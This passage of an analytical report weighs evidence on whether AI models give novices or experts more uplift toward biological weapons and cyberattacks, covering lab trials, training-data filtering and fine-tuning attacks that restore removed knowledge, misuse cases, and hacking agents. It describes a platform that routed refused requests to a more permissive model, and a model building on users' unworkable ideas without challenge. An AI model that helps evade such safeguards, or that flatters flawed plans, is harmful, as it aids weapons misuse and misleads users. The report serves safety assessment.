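Hong and colleagues also checked whether people with more biology experience gained more or less from the models, and found no clear evidence of either. They checked only the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the later ones. For each standard deviation increase in experience on their survey, the models' effect on the odds of success was multiplied by 0.68, which would suggest that more experienced people gained less. But the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.36, so the data are compatible with either a much smaller benefit for experienced people or a moderately larger one.

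The participants also had very little experience. On the experience survey, the average participant scored below 5 out of 30, and about half a point out of six on the part about growing cells. The trial compared people who knew almost nothing with people who knew slightly more, so its result is little evidence of how a novice compares with a working virologist.

General reasoning ability did matter. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully. People with access to the models had about 1.8 times the odds of those without. The reasoning score made about as much difference with the models as without them, so it didn't predict who would benefit from AI.

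#### Other laboratory evidence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to genetically modify harmless bacteria. Some had a reasoning model, while others had only the internet. With about ten participants, the pilot could detect only a very large effect.

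The UK AI Security Institute has been more positive. Transformer quotes its finding from internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. This needn't conflict with the Active Site trial, where some novices succeeded with models and some without. The quoted finding doesn't include a success rate for people without a model, so it can't be used to calculate how much the model helped. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes its result as a snapshot and calls for repeated measurements in real laboratories. The trial used models from mid-2025, and current models are far more capable.

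### Biologists with doctorates

AI companies sometimes report trials with more highly trained people in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July and listed a trial of this kind for Anthropic, but none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the other four. OpenAI's 2024 trial was presumably too old to count. In Anthropic's small trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a novice trial and report that its results contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

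In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial in which Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. On the overall marking scheme, they earned about 64% of the points and the internet group about 37%. Nobody wrote a complete protocol. In an earlier trial, biologists who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high as those without a model.

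Biologists therefore still gain from models on written work, despite their years of training. But that training didn't visibly improve on what the model could do alone. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, with extra tools and no biologist, and those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists' protocols with the same model. If that held up in a larger test, a novice who copied the agent's answer would have matched a person with a doctorate using the same model, at least on the written protocol.

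#### Where specialists kept an advantage

In a second trial from the same system card, ten biologists with doctorates tried to plan a catastrophic biological scenario using Mythos Preview. Every plan had serious flaws. Graders noticed that when a user proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes developed it without challenging it. In a separate exercise, specialists in virology and weapons defence consistently produced largely feasible plans with the model. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model amplifies users' existing abilities.

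The comparison doesn't establish that specialists received more uplift. Anthropic acknowledges that experts can work out credible plans without a model, so their success with the model partly reflects what they could already do. When Anthropic asked them to rate the uplift, the median answer was 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

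Several specialists independently remarked that the model "helps most where the user knows least". If so, the model substitutes for prior knowledge. But one of them noted that people are worse at spotting the model's mistakes outside their own field, so it may only seem more helpful there. Self-reported uplift can't show whether the model actually helps more or only seems to.

#### Generalists against specialists

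Two later exercises tested more directly whether a model can make up for missing expertise. Both involved defending a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. In the one Anthropic reported in June 2026, six biologists each worked for 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5 and a partner skilled at using AI. Three were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better and more feasible strategies than all three specialist teams. Anthropic concluded that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge.

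Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three generalist teams, and reported the results in a September 2026 system card. This time the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing technical details and steering the model towards alternatives. For example, they noticed that several of the genes meant to protect the crop would interfere with each other, a problem missing from the model's responses.

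With five or six teams in each exercise, one unusually good or bad team could reverse the result. Neither exercise included teams without a model, so the gap between specialists and generalists without one has to be assumed. That gap may not have been large, since seven of the nine participants who rated the September task called it impossible without the model. If specialists couldn't have done it either, then both groups started near zero and gained about the same amount, and the model made a new task possible for everyone rather than closing a gap.

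In chemistry, Anthropic reported a pattern closer to the one OpenAI found in 2024. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on chemical weapons, the model was more useful to people with more scientific expertise and more skill at using AI. Seven chemists with doctorates but no weapons background still did significantly better with the model than three who had only the internet.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises how much weight Anthropic places on exercises like these. It notes that the evaluations for Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry, and that no outside organisation checked the conclusions. Panels this small are unreliable. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a zero.

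### Do experts gain more than novices?

None of the trials since 2024 supplies all four measurements that the comparison requires.

| Trial | Less expert, no model | Less expert, with model | More expert, no model | More expert, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, questions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with less time | No |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | Yes | Yes | No | No |
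| Anthropic, Mythos Preview protocols | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, crop exercises | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Comparing novices in one trial with doctorate holders in another can't fill the gaps, because the trials measured different outcomes and used different tasks and models. The UK AI Security Institute counted protocols that passed a minimum standard, and novices' odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI. Anthropic averaged marks, and doctorate holders' scores rose from 37% to 64% of the points.

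The results suggest when a user's knowledge substitutes for a model's help and when it makes that help more valuable. If the answer is already in the scientific literature, the model can find and explain it, so a person who knows that literature has less to gain. The long virology task with the key paper fits this pattern, as do the exam questions on which assisted novices overtook experts. If the model makes mistakes that only a trained person would notice, the user's training makes the model more useful. Anthropic observed this with Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught its errors more often, and those who didn't more often carried them forward. Junior scientists who tested the same model also reported that they needed their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful answers.

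Most real projects involve both kinds of work, so a person's overall expertise may matter less than which parts of the project they already understand. A virologist needs little help planning how to grow a virus but might need a lot with data analysis. As models make fewer mistakes, being able to catch them should become less of an advantage, so novices would benefit more relative to experts. The crop exercises are consistent with such a shift but are too small to demonstrate it.

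Some critics think novice trials measure the wrong thing. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that, for the most extreme risks, what matters is the uplift to experts. Experts start much closer to success, so even a modest improvement might be enough for one to complete a weapon. But novices vastly outnumber experts, so they could still account for most of the added harm, as in the hospital example. Deciding between these views would require each group's success rate on a complete task, and no trial comes close to measuring that for experts.

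### Why do the gains shrink in the laboratory?

Both large novice trials used models from mid-2025, so better models in one trial can't explain the difference in their results. The laboratory trial's low power can't explain all of it either, because its pooled estimate makes an improvement above about 2.6-fold unlikely, while accuracy on the written questions in the other trial rose about 3.4-fold. A ceiling effect explains part of the difference, since more than half of the novices grew cells successfully without models. But that doesn't apply to assembling DNA, where fewer than one in five succeeded without models and slightly fewer with them.

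Hong and colleagues propose that novices can't tell good answers from bad ones. Experts write the questions used to test models in technical language, but someone without their background may not recognise an incomplete reply or know what to ask next. The DNA task, which required people to analyse genetic sequences and choose matching materials, supports this. The models often got both steps wrong. People with models sent their first request for materials sooner than people without, but the two groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

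But novices also judged answers poorly on the written questions, where the models still gave them a large uplift. Even when novices using models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they scored only about 45% on average. Yet those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that novices sometimes did worse by overruling correct advice. When people can't judge answers, how well they do by trusting a model depends on how often it is right. Poor judgement therefore explains the gap only if the models gave worse answers in the laboratory, as they apparently did for the DNA task.

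Another possibility is that novices don't know how to elicit a model's best work. On the written tests, novices using the best models scored well below the models alone, which shows that this happens. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of their cells or equipment might have helped the model diagnose a fault. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't clearly more successful, which counts against the idea that novices simply needed to use AI more. They may have needed to use it better, and four hours of training may not have been enough to teach them how. In Anthropic's crop exercises, where every biologist had a partner skilled in AI, generalists did about as well as specialists.

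Elicitation has the same weakness as judgement as an explanation for the gap, because the novices answering questions also elicited poorly and still improved several-fold. It could explain the gap only if eliciting useful answers were harder in a laboratory. That is plausible, because a novice can paste a written question into a model word for word, but one whose cells are dying must first work out what to describe.

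The remaining explanation is that written tests leave out the physical work. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see a technique to learn it. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. In Anthropic's trial of planning a catastrophic scenario with Mythos 5, teams likewise reported less uplift for acquiring and producing the material than for most other parts of the plan.

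In the Active Site trial, models helped most clearly with growing cells, which depends on sterile handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. They did not help with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing and analysing sequences. If physical skill were the main obstacle, models should have helped least with the most hands-on work. The UK AI Security Institute's tests also cast doubt on separating knowledge neatly from manual skill, because models gave troubleshooting advice for laboratory experiments that was up to 90% better than that of human experts. How far instruction can replace practised skill is disputed more widely, but in the Active Site trial wrong information held novices back at least as visibly as poor manual skill did.

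The three explanations also imply different results for trained biologists. If judgement is the bottleneck, biologists should gain more than novices from a model in the laboratory, because they can catch its mistakes. If physical skill is the bottleneck, they should gain less, because they already have that skill. If elicitation is the bottleneck, their training in biology should matter less than their experience with AI. A trial that gave biologists the same laboratory tasks, with and without a model, could test these predictions, but nobody appears to have published one.

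## Can withheld data or missing laboratory skill hold back a user with a capable model?

Long before language models existed, weapons scholars asked whether written instructions can replace practised skill. A newer question is whether developers can keep such instructions out of a model by removing hazardous material from its training data. Missing skill or withheld data can hold a user back only if the user has no other way to get what the model doesn't provide.

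### Why Soviet factories failed with full instructions

The argument that missing laboratory skill is a barrier rests largely on past state programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work with them, and adapting the protocol to the site took three more years of tests. Even then, the weapon differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

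The Stepnogorsk staff had documents, materials, equipment and state backing, so skill was almost the only kind of side information they lacked. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of this skill is tacit. People may not know they have it, and a team's collective knowledge tends to disappear when the team splits up. Covert programmes also usually have to organise work in ways that make learning harder in order to avoid detection.

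On this view, an AI model's advice is another set of written instructions, and even flawless instructions don't teach a beginner to handle equipment or adapt a procedure to a different laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes the same argument and notes that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades.

### The argument that words are enough

Brent and McKelvey think models can put the necessary know-how into words. They give the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal expertise who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make explosives in 2011. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses. From these cases they draw a list of "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures.

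The preprint *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025) describes conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). It rates their guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA as accurate, and concludes that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. It adds that existing tests overlook how much AI can help people who are already skilled.

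The Norwegian case is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. He had no language model, so if written material was enough for him, people can do more without a model than the sceptics think, and a model adds less. One success also doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. The poliovirus conversations are more relevant, but they tested whether the models could produce the right words, not whether a person could act on them.

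The Soviet example is incomplete too, because it can't show how much a model would have helped the staff at Stepnogorsk. They first had only documents, and then had experts in the room. They never had an adviser who could answer questions at any hour but couldn't take over at the bench, and a model is closer to that than to documents or on-site experts.

The two sides also consider different endpoints. Brent and McKelvey's test case ends with a live virus. Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that a biological agent is not yet a weapon, because people still have to produce it in quantity, keep it stable and find a way to spread it, all of which require different skills. A model might therefore make an agent much easier to obtain without helping much with the later stages.

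#### Which predictions have evidence behind them?

| Question | If tacit knowledge is the barrier | If words can replace it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can models describe the know-how accurately? | Only in part | Yes | Yes for one test case, in the judgement of Brent and McKelvey |
| Do novices with a model complete laboratory work that they would otherwise fail? | Rarely | Often | No clear gain in the Active Site trial, which used models from mid-2025 |
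| Can a trained team take over a process without its inventors on site? | Only slowly | Much faster with a model | None |
| Can a small group get through every stage of a project? | Very unlikely | More likely with a model | None |

The untested predictions in the last two rows matter most to Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, because her examples concern trained teams and whole programmes. Testing them safely would be hard, but researchers could use a harmless industrial process instead of a weapon. They could give two teams the same protocol, let only one use a model, and measure how long each took to make the process work at a new site.

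Ouagrham-Gormley also predicts that people who need a model's help won't notice when its advice is bad, which *Bio hazards* calls the "fundamental paradox of uplift". The biology trials give this prediction some support, but her argument about physical skill and local conditions is more durable, because it would hold even if the model were never wrong.

An attacker might also get round a lack of skill by paying for it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of knowledge related to biological weapons, answers the objection that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck by arguing that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease it, and that some kinds of knowledge help people obtain materials. If automation and outsourcing do ease it, money and the ability to manage contractors would replace some of the practised skill. Ouagrham-Gormley would expect a different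 problem to arise, because someone would still have to make the separately acquired pieces work together.

### Removing dangerous material from training

Researchers can test the effect of withheld data more cleanly than the effect of missing skill, because they can train two models that differ only in their training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, using language models with 6.9 billion parameters each.

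The researchers first used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They then searched the training data for documents that contained two or more of these terms. The stronger of their two filters removed every such document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed the suspect documents to a classifier, a small model trained to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology. This removed only about 5% of that phase's documents. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

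O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the multiple-choice biology questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*, which cover knowledge that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, nearly as high as the unfiltered model's score of about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than random guessing, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

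#### Can an attacker put the knowledge back?

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, generally fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant scientific text. They also still lacked the withheld knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which undid one of the leading alternatives to filtering.

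O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover fairly harmless material, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dataset of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering raises the side information an attacker needs from the ability to run a training program to possession of an expensive specialist dataset, though it doesn't make an attack impossible.

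### When the user supplies the missing text

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each in two versions: a "closed-book" version, which the model had to answer from what it had learned in training, and an "open-book" version, which included the abstract containing the answer. When given the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well.

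This experiment directly tests whether side information can replace a model's own knowledge, because filtering changes what the model knows and the abstract changes what the user supplies. The unfiltered model has a large advantage when the user supplies no document, but most of it disappears when the user supplies the right one. The model's knowledge and the user's document are therefore substitutes on this task, as GPT-5 and the extra film ratings were in the Netflix experiment.

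However, the test was very favourable to the user, because O'Brien and colleagues wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract. A person with the document wouldn't have needed the model. They concede that a model with web search also adds little if the material is easy to find. The test shows that a filtered model can read and use a hazardous text, but not whether it could combine twenty incomplete papers and infer what they omit, which is help an attacker would be more likely to need.

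The models were also small and not very capable. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data, and it might make better use of whatever documents the user had. Both effects would make filtering less protective as models improve, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

Filtering therefore does little against a specialist who can give the model the relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, circuit breaking, offers partial protection in this case. It retrains a finished model to disrupt its processing of hazardous subjects, so the model fails even when the prompt contains the answer. But none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

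For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. The developer could remove hazardous material from the model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted scientists could connect to the model. The developer would then control that side information directly, although it couldn't stop people from bringing their own documents.

### A smaller effect on hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model it announced in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot compared three versions on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

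| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could recover about half of the performance Moonshot had removed by downloading that model instead.

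The effect may have been so much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* for at least two reasons. One is that O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began, whereas K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with a great deal of additional training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The cuts to that additional training couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned.

The other possible explanation is the kind of ability involved. The biology questions test specific facts, and a model can hardly answer them if those facts are missing from its training data. Exploiting a software flaw depends heavily on understanding code, and Moonshot was training the model to be as good at code as possible. O'Brien and colleagues similarly expect filtering to work well for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Moonshot's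 comparison can't separate the two explanations, and it didn't vary how much information the model received about each flaw.

### Specialised biological models

Some AI models work with DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers can leave hazardous sequences out of the training data, much as O'Brien and colleagues left out documents, or limit access through licences and trusted-user schemes. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that general-purpose AI agents could weaken these protections. An agent might help a user restore an ability the developer had filtered out, approximate a restricted tool using public papers and software, or find an unrestricted alternative.

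The Forum says agents may increasingly be able to do this, but it does not measure how well they do it. If it is right, the agent would supply the programming and machine-learning skill, and the user would mainly need suitable data. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments point the same way for language models, since O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle to undoing a filter. Access to the most sensitive biological datasets would then matter more as agents improve, because it would be one of the few things an attacker still had to obtain.

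Researchers already restrict some data of this kind. The WMDP team shares its collection of biology documents only with people who register for access. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents their filter had removed. Those documents came from ordinary training data, so a determined person could collect them again, but would have to do the work of finding and sorting them.

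Restrictions hinder science, because biologists use the same data to develop vaccines and track outbreaks, and other laboratories need it to check published results. They also do little about data that people have already copied. Ouagrham-Gormley objects more broadly to regulation as a first response to new technology. She argues that rules designed around worst cases can block medical uses, and that governments should first study what scientists who use AI in their experiments can actually do with it. She prefers export controls and inspections, which make it harder for a covert programme to acquire expertise and fit the stages of its work together.

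### What real users already had

Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could also have contributed to weapons. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and they got access through resellers or disguised connections. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm.

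| User | What they already had | What Claude added |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists using an unauthorised AI platform | Scientific posts and a project planned at a military institute | Nothing on the first requests, which a filter blocked; later, editing of research documents |
| A researcher studying bird flu | An established institution and probably virus samples | Study planning, data analysis and editing |
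| A reseller's customer writing for a state-associated laboratory | High-containment facilities | A complete draft grant application |
| A researcher cataloguing venoms | A state-supported programme | Help with the catalogue and with software for designing new molecules |
| A researcher redesigning toxins | A national research programme | Computational work and progress reports |

The users in these cases had most of what Ouagrham-Gormley says a weapons programme needs, including trained people, laboratories and institutional support. Claude mainly saved them time on planning, analysis and writing. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters had restricted the researcher to its weakest models, whose contribution Anthropic described as "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". In the grant case, the more capable Claude Opus 5 wrote the central hypothesis, the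 experimental design and the statistical plan in about an hour. That could save a lot of time, but writing an application is a small part of a research project.

These cases don't measure how much Claude increased anyone's chance of making a weapon. Anthropic doesn't know how the same scientists would have performed without Claude, or whether they were trying to make a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times it was "an incredibly nuanced situation" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

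None of the five cases involved a novice, but this is weak evidence that models can't help novices. Anthropic designed its filters mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, so the filters should block many of them early in a conversation. The filters largely let the venom and toxin work through because it involved new compounds and had plausible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably identify intent from such technical requests, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

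The first case also shows how easily users can replace a model that refuses to help. The platform's developer built a system that routed requests to a more permissive competing model if Claude would reject them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days. Without Claude, these virologists would realistically have used another company's model, so Claude's refusals held them back only where Claude was better than that model.

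## Do unskilled attackers gain more from AI than skilled ones in cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological ones because volunteers can break into a practice network without endangering anyone. In chatbot trials from 2024 and 2025, less skilled people tended to gain more than trained ones, though chance could explain many of the differences. Agents, which carry out an attack instead of advising a person, can now finish attacks that both novices and technical users failed to complete. In real attacks, at least one unskilled attacker has used AI to break into hundreds of poorly defended systems, while a skilled group has used it to keep ahead of its targets' defences.

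### Novices and technical users with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND to study attackers below expert level. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants. They were either novices or "technical" participants, and a few of the technical group had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use leading models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. They had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete attack.

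On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. The interaction is therefore −13 points, which would make the model a substitute for technical skill. But most of the uplifts for whole chains were not statistically significant, and a difference between two uplifts is even less certain. If the participants fell into four equal groups of about 39, the 13-point difference would have a standard error of up to 16 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

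Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains can't show which group the models helped more. Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences weren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed.

The models helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Participants with technical experience would already have had much of that, which could explain why they gained less. Because the help came mostly at the start, the danger is also limited, since a novice who starts an attack but can't finish it doesn't gain access to the system.

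Safeguards also slowed participants down. The models refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker with an unrestricted model of the same ability would have lost less time, so the trial may understate what such an attacker could gain.

#### The same challenges, with an agent

RAND's researchers later gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent that can write and run programs on its user's computer. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each challenge in under an hour, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The whole exercise cost less than $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung.

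This changes the comparison between novices and technical users. Without AI, both groups had almost no chance of completing the harder chains. If an agent can now finish the work for either group, both gain nearly 100 percentage points, and the interaction between skill and AI access is close to zero. An expert who could have finished without AI would only save time.

That calculation assumes that a novice would do as well with the agent as RAND's researchers did, which nobody tested. A novice would first have to install Claude Code, although Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with that. One model also used progress that another model had already made on the same target, so at least one run was easier than a fresh attack. Most importantly, nobody was defending the practice systems. A real company might notice the intrusion and shut it down, and an experienced attacker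 would probably be better at avoiding that.

### Penetration testers with an agent

Penetration testers break into a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a trial of this work and paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI agent, Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone spent eight hours attacking an identical practice network and earned 1 to 8 points for each weakness they demonstrated, depending on its severity. The researchers also ran the agent once without a tester.

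| | Testers without AI | Testers with the agent | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the agent scored higher. The gap between the groups was widest among ordinary performers, with the median tester with the agent scoring 43.5 points more than the median tester without it, but the highest score came from someone working unaided. These results are consistent with the agent helping weak testers a lot and the strongest very little. They are only weak evidence of this, because each group's top score came from a single person and the main comparison pools all 20 pairs instead of separating experienced testers from inexperienced ones.

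Results from inside the network support the same conclusion. The three unaided testers who got in found weaknesses on an average of 8.0 machines, and the 13 who got in with the agent found them on an average of 7.8. The agent helped many more people get in, but on average they got no further than the few who got in without it.

#### What did the testers add?

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and the agent can get further together than either can alone, because the agent on its own found 22 weaknesses but never reached the internal network. The agent ran alone only once, which is too few runs to establish this. Seven of the 20 testers who used the same agent didn't reach the internal network either, so if the agent alone had the same 65% chance of success as they did, it would still fail about one time in three.

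The records of what the testers did are more informative. Of their 1,131 interventions, 196 (17%) gave the agent information, 544 told it what to do next, and 243 restricted or stopped it. Information also changed the agent's direction less often than instructions did. The agent stayed on the same path after 74% of the interventions that gave it information, compared with 55% of those that told it what to do next. These counts don't show which interventions mattered, since one useful fact could be worth more than many instructions.

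Some of the most useful interventions were about when to give up on a target. Working alone, the agent kept attacking one website without getting deeper into the network. When another agent stalled on the same site, its tester sent it back to a different application, and the agent got inside from there. Twelve of the 13 testers who got in with the agent used that application.

In another case, the agent concluded that it had run out of options. The tester asked it to look further, and it eventually reached the internal network. A different tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. Asking an agent to keep trying takes more persistence than expertise, and an attacker may be able to replace some of that persistence by paying for more computing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested agents on two simulated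 networks and found that raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The increase required no particular technical skill from the operator.

Expertise still mattered elsewhere. Two of the unaided testers got inside through a network gateway, a route that failed for the only tester who had the agent try it. The unaided group also found 11 serious weaknesses that nobody with the agent found. As well as adding to what a skilled person would have done, the agent drew testers towards the same few routes, which may be a disadvantage for someone able to find a better one.

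### Why did the two trials differ so much?

The RAND trial found little clear uplift and the penetration-testing trial found a lot, but they differed in several ways at once.

| | RAND trial | RAND's re-test | Penetration-testing trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 157 novices and technical users | Researchers using simple prompts | 40 people, paired by experience |
| AI | Chatbots based on 2025 models | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
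| Task | Three attack chains | The same challenges | Open-ended attack on a practice network |
| Result | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | The agent solved everything | 65% got inside with AI and 15% without |

The change in AI is the best-supported explanation for the gap between the trials. RAND's re-test used the same challenges and prompts that needed no expertise. Almost nobody had finished the harder chains before, but the agent solved them all. That change is large enough to explain the gap without the other differences.

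The scoring probably contributed to the larger uplift. Yu and colleagues gave points for each weakness, so partial progress counted, whereas the main measure in the RAND trial was finishing a whole chain. But scoring can't explain why so many more testers reached the internal network, since that result didn't depend on partial credit. The participants' skill may also matter. All 40 testers broke into the outer part of the network, including those without AI, so they were probably more capable than RAND's novices. These trials can't rule out that skilled people get more out of an agent, which would explain some of the larger uplift.

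RAND's re-test used newer models and also let them act on their own, so it can't show which change mattered more. A capture-the-flag competition, in which players attack deliberately flawed programs to find hidden text, helps separate the two effects. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 players a chat assistant that offered three Claude models. The researchers also had four kinds of agent attempt the same challenges with the same models.

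The best agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, earned 4,900 points in about four hours of running time, which would have placed it second in the 24-hour competition. It cost less than $100. Players could consult the same model, so gaps in its knowledge can't have held most of them back. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to poor prompts and missing context, which an agent avoids by writing its own prompts and running its own tools. The model mattered too, because the same agent earned only 1,100 points with the weaker Haiku 3.5. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, so the comparison wasn't quite even, but the result suggests that RAND's chatbot users also achieved much less with their models than the models could have achieved alone.

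### Does AI close the gap between novices and experts?

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use it to find flaws, and defenders use it to study malicious software. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 self-described novices and 24 experts to analyse two programs each. Each person had AI for one program, chosen at random, and not for the other. The researchers scored each person's written explanation out of 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now about two years old.

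Novices understood the programs about 98% faster with AI, which brought them close to the experts' rate. Experts showed no significant change. AI sometimes misled them with invented details, especially when they were looking for security flaws.

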